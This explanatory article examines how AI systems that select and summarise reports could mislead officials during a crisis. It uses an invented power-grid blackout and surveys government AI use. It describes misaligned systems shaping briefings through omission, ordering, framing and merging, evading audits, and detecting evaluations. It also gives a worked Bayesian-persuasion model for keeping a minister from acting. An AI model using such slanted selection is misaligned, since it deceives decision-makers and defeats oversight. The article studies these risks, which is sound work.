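# AI intermediaries filtering what human decision-makers see during a crisis

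## What does it mean for AI to stand between events and the people who respond?

An AI intermediary is an AI system that selects, ranks, summarises, translates or drafts the information a person acts on. Examples include a search tool that returns ten documents out of ten thousand and a language model that condenses a day of messages into a one-page brief. A person still makes the decision, usually an official, a commander or a control-room operator, but the intermediary largely determines what that person knows when deciding. Such a system could therefore steer the response to a crisis without operating equipment or issuing orders, whether because of a fault, tampering or aims that nobody intended it to have.

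This arrangement matters more in a crisis. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's guide to managing emergencies, defines a crisis as any event that does or could seriously damage human welfare, the environment or the country's security. Because the definition includes harm that has not happened yet, whether officials recognise a crisis at all depends on the reports that reach them. Some crises build over weeks, while others, such as a cyberattack on the health and social care system, can arrive with almost no warning. In the acute phase, officials must make decisions with serious consequences, with little time and incomplete information. A minister's staff can telephone people and compare accounts if they have a week, but mostly not if they have an hour. While nobody yet knows what has happened, officials have nothing to compare the first coherent account with.

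### The reporting chain

In an invented case, circuit breakers open at six substations on a winter evening and two towns lose power. The regional grid operator suspects a cyberattack. Within two hours, 4,000 reports arrive: alarm logs, calls from field engineers, customer complaints, police notes, warnings from security firms and social media posts. An AI system selects 40 of them and drafts a one-page summary that cites 12. A minister reads the first five sentences on the way into a meeting, then must decide whether to order grid operators across the country to cut the remote links they use to control their substations. Delay could black out more regions if an attacker is moving through those links, but if the cause lies elsewhere, the order would take away the tool engineers need to restore power quickly.

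The reporting chain runs from the event, through raw reports, selection and summary, to the person who decides, and every step loses some information.

Some information is lost before any AI is involved. A substation with a broken sensor sends no alarm, and the engineer who knows most may be too busy to write anything down, so the 4,000 reports are already incomplete.

Selection then removes 3,960 of the 4,000 items. Most of these should go, because a single outage can set off hundreds of near-identical alarms. But suppose one of the removed items is a maintenance note recording that a supplier installed new control software at all six substations that same afternoon. The note doesn't mention an attack or even an outage, because its author wrote it before the power failed.

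Drafting removes another 28 reports and shortens the 12 that remain. An engineer wrote half a page saying that the breaker commands might have come from outside the operator's network, and that nobody had yet checked the local logs. On the page, this becomes a clause about signs of outside commands. The clause keeps the claim but omits the doubt about it, the time of writing and the name of the person to call.

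The minister makes the last cut by reading only the first five sentences, so the order of the page affects what is left out. According to these sentences, breakers opened at six substations, two towns have no power, an engineer saw signs of outside commands, a security firm has met similar commands in attacks abroad, and further outages are possible. The minister never reaches a line lower down reporting that the operator has not ruled out a technical fault. Nothing in the five sentences hints at the maintenance note, and a reader who has only the page has no way to ask for it.

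### Why someone has to filter

At thirty seconds a report, one person would need more than 33 hours to read all 4,000. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in the Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Sending the minister every report would hide the maintenance note as effectively as leaving it out.

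Human aides have always done this work, and governments have written procedures for it. Britain's central body for an acute crisis is COBR, a Cabinet committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. Under the UK government's guide, departments send situation reports to a "situation cell" in the COBR secretariat, which merges them into a single overview, the Commonly Recognised Information Picture. Staff show it on screens in the room and brief from it at the start of key meetings. In the guide's indicative timetable, the cell finishes the picture an hour after departments submit their reports, and the meeting follows an hour later. The secretariat also has wide discretion over the papers ministers see. It may refuse a substandard paper, replace it with its own note, or attach a cover sheet that directs ministers to the main issues.

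Officials have long had the power to shape what a minister sees. An AI intermediary has it too, but fewer people share it. In the British chain, departments write the reports, the situation cell merges them, and a chief of staff clears the result. The situation cell also has a duty to challenge departments whose reporting does not fit expectations. Each of these people has read more than the minister has, and the minister can ask any of them what they left out. In the grid example, one system both selects the reports and writes the draft. An official who checks the draft against its 12 citations may find them all accurate and still not know what the other 3,988 reports contain.

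### Reporting, recommending and acting

An AI system in a control room or a ministry can report, recommend or act. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in a widely used model of automation, divided the work that machines can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Here, reporting covers the first two, recommending is the third, and acting is the fourth. In the grid example, "there are signs of outside commands" is a report, "cut the remote links" is a recommendation, and a system that sent the disconnection signal itself would be acting.

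The question of AI intermediaries concerns how AI reports events to decision-makers. It covers recommendations only when they rest on the AI's own account of events, because a minister who accepts the advice to "cut the links" has then accepted that account too. Systems that act on the world directly raise other problems, for which engineers have tools such as limits on permissions. Those limits do little when an AI only reports, because a minister who believes its report can order every substation in the country disconnected, even if the AI has no authority over a single breaker.

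Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes human work instead of simply replacing it. Once an AI reads the 4,000 reports, the aides who used to read them check its draft instead, and they need different information to do that.

### Three causes of a wrong picture

If the new software caused the blackout, the minister's understanding of events is wrong. The error could have arisen in three ways, and the five sentences would look the same in each case.

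The first is honest error. The AI ranked the maintenance note seven-hundredth because the note shared no words with the reports about an attack. Or the AI hallucinated, meaning that it presented inaccurate output as fact, and the security firm never mentioned attacks abroad.

An outside attacker who wanted the links cut could produce the same page, for example by sending false warnings to the operator's public inbox, knowing that an AI would read them. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *attack surface* in its glossary as the set of points on the system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the briefing system, those points include the inbox, the social media feed, the sensors in the field and the supplier who updates the model.

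Finally, the cause could lie in the system's own aims. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define "misalignment" as an AI's tendency to use its abilities against human intentions, values or norms. A misaligned system, they write, might for example give false information or conceal undesirable actions to keep pursuing its goal. A misaligned briefing system might leave out the maintenance note because officials rely on the system more during an attack. The AI company Anthropic uses the term "decision sabotage" for cases where a model serves its own interests by shaping what decision-makers learn.

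An AI system can be misaligned without having a plan. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Developers may train a system towards an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but it wasn't right more often. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from good examples. One agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The first problem could arise in a ministry if developers reward a briefing system for pages that officials rate highly. If officials prefer clear stories, the system will learn to write them, and its mistakes will tend to make events look clearer than they are, even if nobody has attacked the system and it has no scheme of its own.

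The cause matters because each one calls for a different remedy. Honest errors occur whether or not anyone is checking, so an official who reads a random sample of the rejected reports should be able to estimate how often they occur. An attacker needs a way into the system, so closing entry points helps. A system with aims of its own might behave well whenever it detects a check, which would defeat the sampling, and it needs no entry point because it is already inside. Current systems can detect checks, as Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.

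### Where the worry came from

Much of the current concern goes back to two essays by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Both describe people who keep their formal authority but can no longer see what is going on.

Part I of the earlier essay, Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), observes that machine learning is good at goals people can measure over short periods and poor at goals they cannot. For example, people can measure whether a system has persuaded someone, but not whether it has helped them find out what is true. As institutions hand more work to such systems, Christiano expects that doing well on the measures will stop serving the real goals, and several of his examples involve information. Advisors manipulate investors into believing that their money has done some good. Law enforcement, judged by complaints and reported feelings of safety, improves its figures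 by suppressing complaints and "hiding information about law enforcement failures". Legislation comes to undermine the public's ability to perceive problems. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Part II concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake. Early on they make themselves useful, for instance by offering sensible policy recommendations so that more people consult them. Christiano argues that an unrecoverable catastrophe would probably come during a conflict, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery first becomes impossible and a local shock can set off further failures. Automated systems would then break down together in a cascade. He also allows that people could lose control without any overt catastrophe. For example, military leaders might one day issue an order and find that nobody carries it out. He does not describe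 a doctored briefing in either case. The fear that an AI intermediary might mislead a minister during a blackout combines the emergency in Part II with the loss of sight in Part I, which happens over years and without an emergency. That combination needs its own arguments, which the essay does not give.

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) comes closer. "Outer" alignment is the problem of giving a system the right objective, and in this story the objective is roughly that things should look good to the people checking. In one crude early failure, automated drones in a war game let the enemy take a city as long as they could corrupt its outgoing communications to make everything there appear fine. People respond sensibly by adding satellites and cameras, auditing the auditors, and penalising any deception they later discover. Meanwhile, the world becomes too complicated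 to follow, and chief executives can talk as if they understand their own companies only because machine-learning assistants supply their talking points. Society has built a huge system "designed to make sure that there are never any reports of trouble". Some AI auditors always find nothing wrong, while more sceptical ones always find a danger they can't explain in terms a person would understand, and people stop listening to either. Eventually the systems for detecting problems fail completely without any report showing it.

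The war game is the episode most like the grid example. The grid case is easier for a misaligned system because an AI that selects and drafts the minister's briefing is already part of the channel, while the drones had to corrupt one that someone else had set up to watch them.

Neither essay offers evidence that any of this will happen. Christiano says his 2021 story assumes that alignment is harder than he expects, that society copes better than he expects and that the result is still worse than he expects. He puts it at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He thinks it would be much less frightening if progress were slow, because people would have time to fix things. He also notes that some researchers would find this particular failure very implausible, because a system with a hidden goal of its own would only have to stop people from taking back control, not keep every sensor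 showing good news.

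## How much of what officials and operators see already passes through AI?

Christiano's systems were fictional, but governments have since put AI into most steps of the reporting chain. AI systems help select which intercepted calls American analysts hear, summarise foreign news for the CIA, draft papers for Congress and answer questions from heads of government. The public evidence consists mainly of user counts and officials' speeches, which don't show what share of a decision-maker's information an AI has selected or written. There is even less evidence about the operators who run dispatch rooms and power grids.

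### Intelligence agencies

AI enters the chain earliest in signals intelligence, where far more material arrives than people could listen to. According to an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, the US National Security Agency has software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can sort millions of intercepted communications and concentrate on the relevant fraction. The same step cut 4,000 reports to 40 in the blackout example. An analyst can play back a call that the software flags, but cannot practically listen to all the others. An analyst who does not speak the language of a call can read only the translation.

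OSIRIS works one step later in the chain, when information is summarized. The CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which collects publicly available information, developed the platform and shares it with other US intelligence agencies. A large language model condenses the material and answers follow-up questions through a chatbot. According to an Aspen Institute paper (2024), OSIRIS "does not produce analytic products" and only helps specialists make sense of the volume of information. Because the sources are public, a specialist who doubts a summary can in principle look up the original.

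In an April 2026 speech, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no human was involved in writing the report. The difference matters because an AI-generated report may still go through an editor and a reviewer before anyone relies on it. Defense One doesn't give the report's subject, identify its readers or describe any checks on it. The episode is therefore good evidence of what the CIA now permits, but it only weakly indicates what policymakers read.

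Under Ellis's plans, the agency would build AI "co-workers" into all of its analytic platforms within two years, Semafor reports. They would triage incoming material, flag trends, draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards. Ellis said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But it would draft the key judgments, which are the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment and usually appear at the top. A hurried reader treats them much as the minister treated the first five sentences of the blackout brief. If a single system did all of this, it would select the material and write the draft, as in the blackout example, and also check its own draft.

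There is still no settled way for readers to recognise AI's contribution to what they read. According to the Cipher Brief column, Ellis has said that CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI-assisted findings. The column lists telling an AI's synthesis from a person's judgement as an open question. It also makes the boldest claim about present use, that some AI-generated products already go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. It names no product or recipient, so the claim is weak evidence by itself.

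The column endorses a future in which an ambassador queries an AI system half an hour before a meeting and receives an up-to-date assessment of threats, and it says elements of this exist today. The analyst would no longer take part in the daily exchange. The system would select and summarise the information, and the interface design would determine whether the ambassador could see the sources.

### The Pentagon's office platform

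The largest user counts come from the US Defense Department. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, which gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) describes how users can chat with a model, upload documents and get answers based on them, draw on the web and run longer research tasks. The platform can therefore search, select, summarise and draft. In June 2026 the department also began moving the data of GAMECHANGER, its search engine for policy documents, into GenAI.mil, which lets staff ask a model what a rule requires.

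Pentagon officials have given conflicting figures for how many people use GenAI.mil. In June, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 users in December, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). In September, another senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day", according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (2026). The next day, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that weekly figure from a top department official.

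Two million people cannot have used the platform in one week if only 1.7 million had ever used it, so either the officials counted different things or one of them was wrong. Mazol's figure of half a million is the most useful because it separates habitual users from people who logged in once, and it is more than six times the total number of users before the launch.

Most of this use seems to be paperwork. Michael said the platform was for "the average employee" and not for "the warfighters in Central Command", and his first example was writing a job description. His second example, which bears more directly on oversight, was an employee who owes Congress an annual report. He said the employee could load all the papers into the system and in five hours get a draft that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. The department has reason to want this help, since the number of reports Congress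 requires from it rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026), citing the US Government Accountability Office. Fortune also reports that Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, had a short-staffed team generate a report for Congress with GenAI.mil, though he did not say which one.

Michael's figures illustrate a possible saving, and nobody measured them in a trial. Some of the 195 hours saved would have gone on typing, formatting and waiting for comments, and cutting those does no harm. Other hours would have gone on reading, and an employee who skips the reading, like the official checking the blackout brief, cannot easily spot omissions. The member of Congress who receives the finished report may not have the papers at all, which would make omissions even harder to spot.

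So far GenAI.mil has run on an unclassified network. Mazol said the department would also put frontier models, the most capable available, on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programs, which hold some of its most closely guarded information. Much of the reporting in a military crisis would travel over the secret and top-secret networks.

### Commanders and control rooms

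Accounts of AI's role closer to combat are harder to reconcile. Michael said in June that every US combatant command now has access to AI, but that specialists draw up target lists "independent of AI". He said AI advises on when to strike the chosen targets, based on the weather and the position of friendly forces. The Cipher Brief column describes a larger role. It reports that AI combined targeting data from across the battlespace in real time to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets during the 38-day air campaign against Iran in 2026.

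That is an average of about 340 targets a day. Both accounts can be true if people chose the targets and AI assembled the information around them. But if the specialists worked from information an AI had already combined, they were independent of the AI only when they made the choice. A commander in that position may see a clear display of a target but not which sensor, database or old report each part of the display came from.

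None of these figures covers emergency dispatchers, disaster managers or power grid operators. Control rooms have long used software that groups and suppresses alarms, and operators may depend on it without anyone counting it as AI. It is much less clear how often a language model now writes the summaries that dispatchers or grid controllers read. In cybersecurity, the column says that AI has benefited operations at the NSA and US Cyber Command, but it does not describe what operators see on their screens. Intelligence and defence thus have systems much like the briefing system in the blackout example, but a regional grid operator's use of one remains a supposition.

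### Presidents and ministers

In December 2025, President Donald Trump met with Elon Musk in the Oval Office and spent hours putting questions to Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, according to TIME's *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026). He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose fall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials said he came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

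Bot Mutiny's *Before the Venezuela Raid, Trump Asked Musk's Grok How Venezuelans Would React* (2026) points out that the account of the session comes from an unnamed official who was present, and that TIME printed no response to it from the White House, Musk or xAI. The account doesn't establish that Grok's answer influenced the raid, since Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats at the time. If it is accurate, though, the reporting chain on this question consisted only of a chatbot and the president. The chatbot's owner was in the room, and the account mentions no analyst. The outcome seems to have raised Trump's trust in the system, although one correct forecast about an unpopular ruler is weak evidence of skill.

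Senior House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked the White House in October 2026 for a closed-door briefing on the president's use of chatbots. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that their letter raised the issue of record-keeping and cited two military cases, a strike on an Iranian school and a misidentified ship. Wilkinson also lists the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the government's personnel office among the agencies using Grok to varying degrees.

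*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes how the campaign group AlgorithmWatch filed freedom of information requests for the chatbot prompts that Germany's chancellor, digital minister and research minister had written in their official capacities. The digital ministry answered that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had so far used no AI chatbots in his role as minister. Yet Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used them for one to two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He would ask for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflect on the answer and ask again, usually four or five times. The research ministry gave a similar reply about its minister, and the chancellery's reply was overdue when AlgorithmWatch published.

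The two statements about Wildberger can both be true only if thinking is not counted as part of a minister's job. An official record of "no use" is therefore weak evidence that a minister's view of a subject has not passed through AI.

Britain has released slightly more. After a request from *New Scientist*, the government published seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT, including which podcasts to appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. It rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious". AlgorithmWatch also describes Redbox, an in-house British tool for research and summaries. In summer 2025 it had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week, or about five messages per user. Counts of official chatbot use can go out of date within months. By October the government was winding Redbox down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot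 Chat had become freely available to many departments.

AlgorithmWatch had no real prompts to study, so it wrote the kind it expected officials to write and varied the details. In one test, it asked a model which policy position the evidence "most strongly supports" for a note to a named politician. Changing the name from a centre-left politician to a centre-right one reversed the answer, even though the prompts repeatedly asked for an evidence-based reply and for uncertainties. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want or expect to hear. The tests were small, and similar changes often made no such difference. But some official guidance tells staff to include the reader's name in a prompt, so an aide who follows it could change the findings without knowing it.

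### How often the summaries are wrong

In Britain's asylum system, as in the minister's arrangement, an AI writes the summary and an official decides. Asylum decisions are not crisis work, but they provide a count of the errors in such an arrangement. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses two tools that run on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. One condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, and the other searches country policy documents and writes an answer. The search tool reached full use in July 2025 and the interview tool in April 2026. The group notes that because both tools write new text, they can omit a fact that bears on the decision.

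The Home Office piloted the tools first and published its evaluation in April 2025. Before the pilot, technical specialists read every interview summary and judged about 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete. According to a legal analysis of the tool (Johari, 2026), 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Fewer than half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave them the correct information, according to The Star's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* (2025).

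The pilot's interview tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case and its search tool saved 37, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. The Home Office reviewed the outcomes and found no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. That finding is limited because the Home Office had removed the faulty summaries from the study, as the campaign group Foxglove points out, so caseworkers never saw them. The pilot therefore tested how well people decide with summaries that specialists have already approved, but not whether a caseworker would notice a faulty one.

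Specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries that the tool generated in ordinary use between April and July 2026, and their spot checks found a higher error rate than the pilot had, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which followed a six-month investigation. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) cites the Home Office's own documents, which show that 45 of the 203 summaries checked failed.

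That is a failure rate of 22%. If the 203 were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between about 17% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%. The comparison is uncertain because the Home Office has not published its marking form, so a "fail" might mean that a summary left out an account of torture or got a minor date wrong. The checkers may also have applied a stricter standard than the specialists in the pilot, and whoever chose the 203 may have picked difficult cases on purpose.

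The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", and that it would publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). This safeguard works only if caseworkers check the summaries against the interview transcript. In the pilot, the summaries had no references to the transcript, so checking one sentence could mean searching the whole interview and losing the time the tool had saved. Applicants can't catch errors in the summary either because, as Illingworth notes, they may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary.

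A test of AI answers about current events comes closer to what an official does when news breaks. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union with the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

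That figure includes answers with sourcing problems as well as factual errors, so it is not the share of answers that were false. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, and 31% had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. More than half of the flawed answers therefore had no major accuracy problem. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. A bad attribution can still harm a decision-maker, because anyone who tries to check the claim is sent to the wrong source or to none. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists invented links and an over-confident tone among the failures.

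These error rates are for 2025 assistants, which newer models have since replaced. The EBU and BBC had already found improvements on an earlier BBC study, though they warned that they could not compare the two sets of results directly. Getting a current error rate would require repeating the test on current systems.

Both counts also come from tasks that are easier to check than a crisis brief. The Home Office's specialists could find omissions because they had the whole interview, and the journalists judged answers about events their own newsrooms had covered.

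## How can a briefing mislead without containing a false statement?

A minister in a crisis, unlike the Home Office's specialists, has nothing to check a briefing against, and an AI intermediary can mislead them with accurate statements alone. Selective reporting means misleading by choosing which true facts to show, in what order and when. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the ways language models deceive into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", which covers technically true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. They call an output deceptive if it systematically leads people to false beliefs, whatever produced it. By that definition, a briefing can deceive a minister even if the system that wrote it had no aim beyond completing it.

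### Distorting a true account

In the examples that follow, the new control software caused the blackout, and each change to the minister's page makes an attack look more likely.

The simplest distortion is omission. The undistorted page has two sentences: "Breakers opened at six substations. A supplier had installed new control software at all six that afternoon." The distorted page has only "Breakers opened at six substations." It is still accurate, and many editors would consider it better because it is shorter. Every summary leaves out nearly everything, so a missing item isn't proof of a fault by itself. To call this omission a fault, someone has to know that the maintenance note about the software exists and why it matters, and in the first two hours perhaps nobody does. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers who build tests for omission face a similar difficulty, because they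 must first specify what the model should have said.

The order of statements in a briefing can mislead even if none are omitted. Moving "The operator has not ruled out a technical fault" from the second sentence to the ninth hides it from a minister who reads only the first five. This is easier to defend afterwards than omission because the sentence was in the briefing. Ranking also matters earlier, when a system selects which reports to pass on. If it keeps only the top 40 of 4,000, a report that slips from 40th place to 41st is dropped.

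Framing changes how a fact sounds. "Two of the region's 60 towns have no power" and "Two entire towns have no power" describe the same outage, but a minister who reads only the second won't learn that the other 58 towns still have electricity.

Models change the order and framing of facts when they are given a goal, even if nobody tells them to mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 invented scenarios in fields such as finance, healthcare and public policy, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. The models summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once in a role with an institutional goal, such as increasing enrolment. The instructions named the goal but not how to pursue it.

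When given a goal, the models still included almost all the facts. The largest shift in which facts they included amounted to one fact in about every eleven summaries, and GPT-5.4 showed no shift. But the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the unfavourable one rose by 3.5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Every model's wording also moved towards the goal, by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 could become "just $8,900".

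These results do not show that omission is the lesser danger in a crisis. A summary of six facts can include all six, so a model can pursue its goal without dropping any. A system that cites 12 of 4,000 reports has to drop the rest, and JANUS does not measure how a goal would affect that choice. It also does not measure merging, delay or narrowed options.

Merging separate reports can imply a link that no source made. Two entries on the undistorted page might be "An engineer thinks the breaker commands may have come from outside the network" and "A security firm has described attacks on power grids abroad." The merged version is "An engineer thinks the breaker commands may have come from outside the network, as in attacks on power grids abroad." Both halves have a real citation, but neither the engineer nor the firm compared the two cases. Shi and colleagues list real citations used out of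 context as a form of distortion. Merging can also make one witness look like several. If a police note only records what the engineer told an officer, "Two reports mention outside commands" is true, although only one person noticed anything.

A system can distort a page by removing doubt, as when the engineer's unchecked suspicion became "There are signs of outside commands." It can also add doubt, for example by changing the maintenance note from "A supplier installed new control software at all six substations this afternoon" to "An unverified note refers to software work at the substations." The word "unverified" is accurate, since nobody has had time to check the note, but most of the other 3,999 reports are unverified too. A reader who sees the warning only on this note will conclude that it is weaker than the rest.

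A briefing can mislead by delaying a report without changing its wording. Suppose the supplier sends a message at ten to eight saying, "Our new software can open breakers by itself after a restart." The message should appear in the brief for the eight o'clock meeting, but it appears word for word in the nine o'clock update, after the minister has ordered the disconnection. Anyone who later compares the archive with the incoming reports will find nothing missing, and will notice the delay only if they also compare the times. Under a fixed timetable like COBR's, a report that misses the deadline by a few minutes may have to wait for the next round.

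A list of options can also mislead, because the minister relies on it to know what is possible. An undistorted list might be "Cut the remote links nationwide, cut them in this region only, or keep them for forty minutes while engineers check the logs." A narrowed version might be "Cut the remote links nationwide, or keep them." Both options are real, and the list is not false unless it is presented as complete. But the minister would not learn from it that checking the logs for forty minutes could settle the question.

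### Why fabrication is easier to catch

Fabrication puts a false statement in the briefing. For example, the engineer's report that "nobody has checked the local logs" becomes "The local logs show commands from outside the network." This could persuade a minister more quickly than any of the other changes, but it is also easier to disprove. A checker only has to compare the sentence with its source, and a telephone call to the engineer would be enough. Investigators can also disprove it after the crisis, when they have the logs and plenty of time.

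A checker can catch a fabrication by opening the cited source, but an invented detail goes unnoticed if nobody does. To catch an omission, the checker has to search the 3,988 reports that the page does not cite. Framing and merging leave no single false sentence to point to, so two careful officials could disagree about whether the page misleads.

Researchers have mostly tested for the kind of deception that is easier to catch. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that all 50 tested fabrication, but only 18% tested omission. Three touched on pragmatic distortion, and none made it the main subject, though JANUS did so two months later. This imbalance could also affect how models behave. If developers penalise false statements but cannot measure slant, a system under pressure to persuade may shift towards slant. Shi and colleagues suggest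 that strategically deceptive systems may favour true but misleading statements because these are the hardest to detect and penalise.

### What a filter can do when the minister knows its rule

A minister who suspects that a briefing is slanted can discount it. Economists have used a theory called Bayesian persuasion to work out how far this helps. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information. The theory assumes that the reader understands how the information was produced and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

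*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the best-known example. A judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants convictions chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must report the results honestly. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30% after a perfect one. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are not. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but still convicts all 60 because each is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

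In the grid example, the filter could likewise produce either of two pages on any evening, using only true sentences. The "alarm" page leads with the signs of outside commands. The "calm" page reads: "Breakers opened at six substations. Two towns have no power. A supplier installed new control software at all six this afternoon. The operator has not ruled out a technical fault. Engineers are on their way." With the calm page, the filter steers the reader toward inaction, perhaps because an attacker has tampered with it or because its developers rewarded it for quiet evenings.

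Suppose an attack is real with probability 0.6, and the minister orders the disconnection if the probability is at least 0.5. This threshold implies that the minister considers a needless disconnection and an ignored attack equally bad. Without any further information, the minister always orders the disconnection, because 0.6 is above the threshold. If the minister is told everything, they stand down in the 40% of cases that are false alarms.

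Now let the filter show the calm page in every false alarm and in two thirds of real attacks. Over 100 such evenings, the numbers are:

| | Calm page | Alarm page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| False alarm | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The minister knows this rule and sees the calm page. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack as

(0.6 × 2/3) ÷ (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4) = 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

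This is exactly the threshold, where the minister would still respond, so the filter has to hide slightly fewer attacks. If it hides 65% of them, the calm page appears on 39 evenings with an attack and 40 without. The probability of an attack is then 39/79, or about 49%, and the minister stands down on 79 evenings out of 100. Hiding slightly more attacks can bring that number arbitrarily close to 80. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid this complication by assuming that a reader who is exactly undecided does what the sender prefers.

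A filter that hides too many attacks no longer keeps the minister from responding. If it hides 70% of them, the probability of an attack given a calm page is 42/82, or about 51%. The minister then responds every time, and the rate of inaction falls from 79% to zero.

A rational minister would follow the calm page, even though it is designed to produce inaction, because it lowers the probability of an attack from 60% to just under 50% and the minister has nothing better to go on. Without any briefing, the minister makes the wrong choice on 40 evenings out of 100, always by disconnecting needlessly. With the filter at its limit, the minister is still wrong on 40 evenings, but now always by ignoring a real attack, which is the kind of error that suits the filter.

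All 20 evenings with an alarm page involve a real attack. The misleading pages are all among the calm ones, so an official who audited only the alarms would find nothing wrong. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that, under the sender's best rule, readers who take the action the sender likes least can be certain that it is the right one.

The filter's power comes from the minister's threshold. A rational reader's beliefs must average out to the starting probability, and here they do: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The filter cannot lower that average, but it can hold the minister's belief just below 0.5 on most evenings by leaving the minister certain of an attack on the rest. If the minister instead cut a share of the links equal to the probability of an attack, the average share cut would be 60% whatever the filter showed. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the gain from persuasion may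 become very small as the number of available actions grows. A slanted filter therefore has the most influence when a system narrows a graded choice to "cut the links, or keep them".

A more cautious minister is harder to keep from acting. If p is the probability of an attack and t is the threshold for responding, with p above t, the highest possible rate of inaction is (1 − p)/(1 − t). A minister who fears an ignored attack much more than a needless disconnection might respond at a probability of 0.2. The limit then falls to 0.4/0.8, or 50%, and the filter can hide only one attack in six. The same caution makes the minister easier to push towards disconnection, though a filter with that aim gains nothing from persuasion in this example, since a minister who hears nothing already cuts the links.

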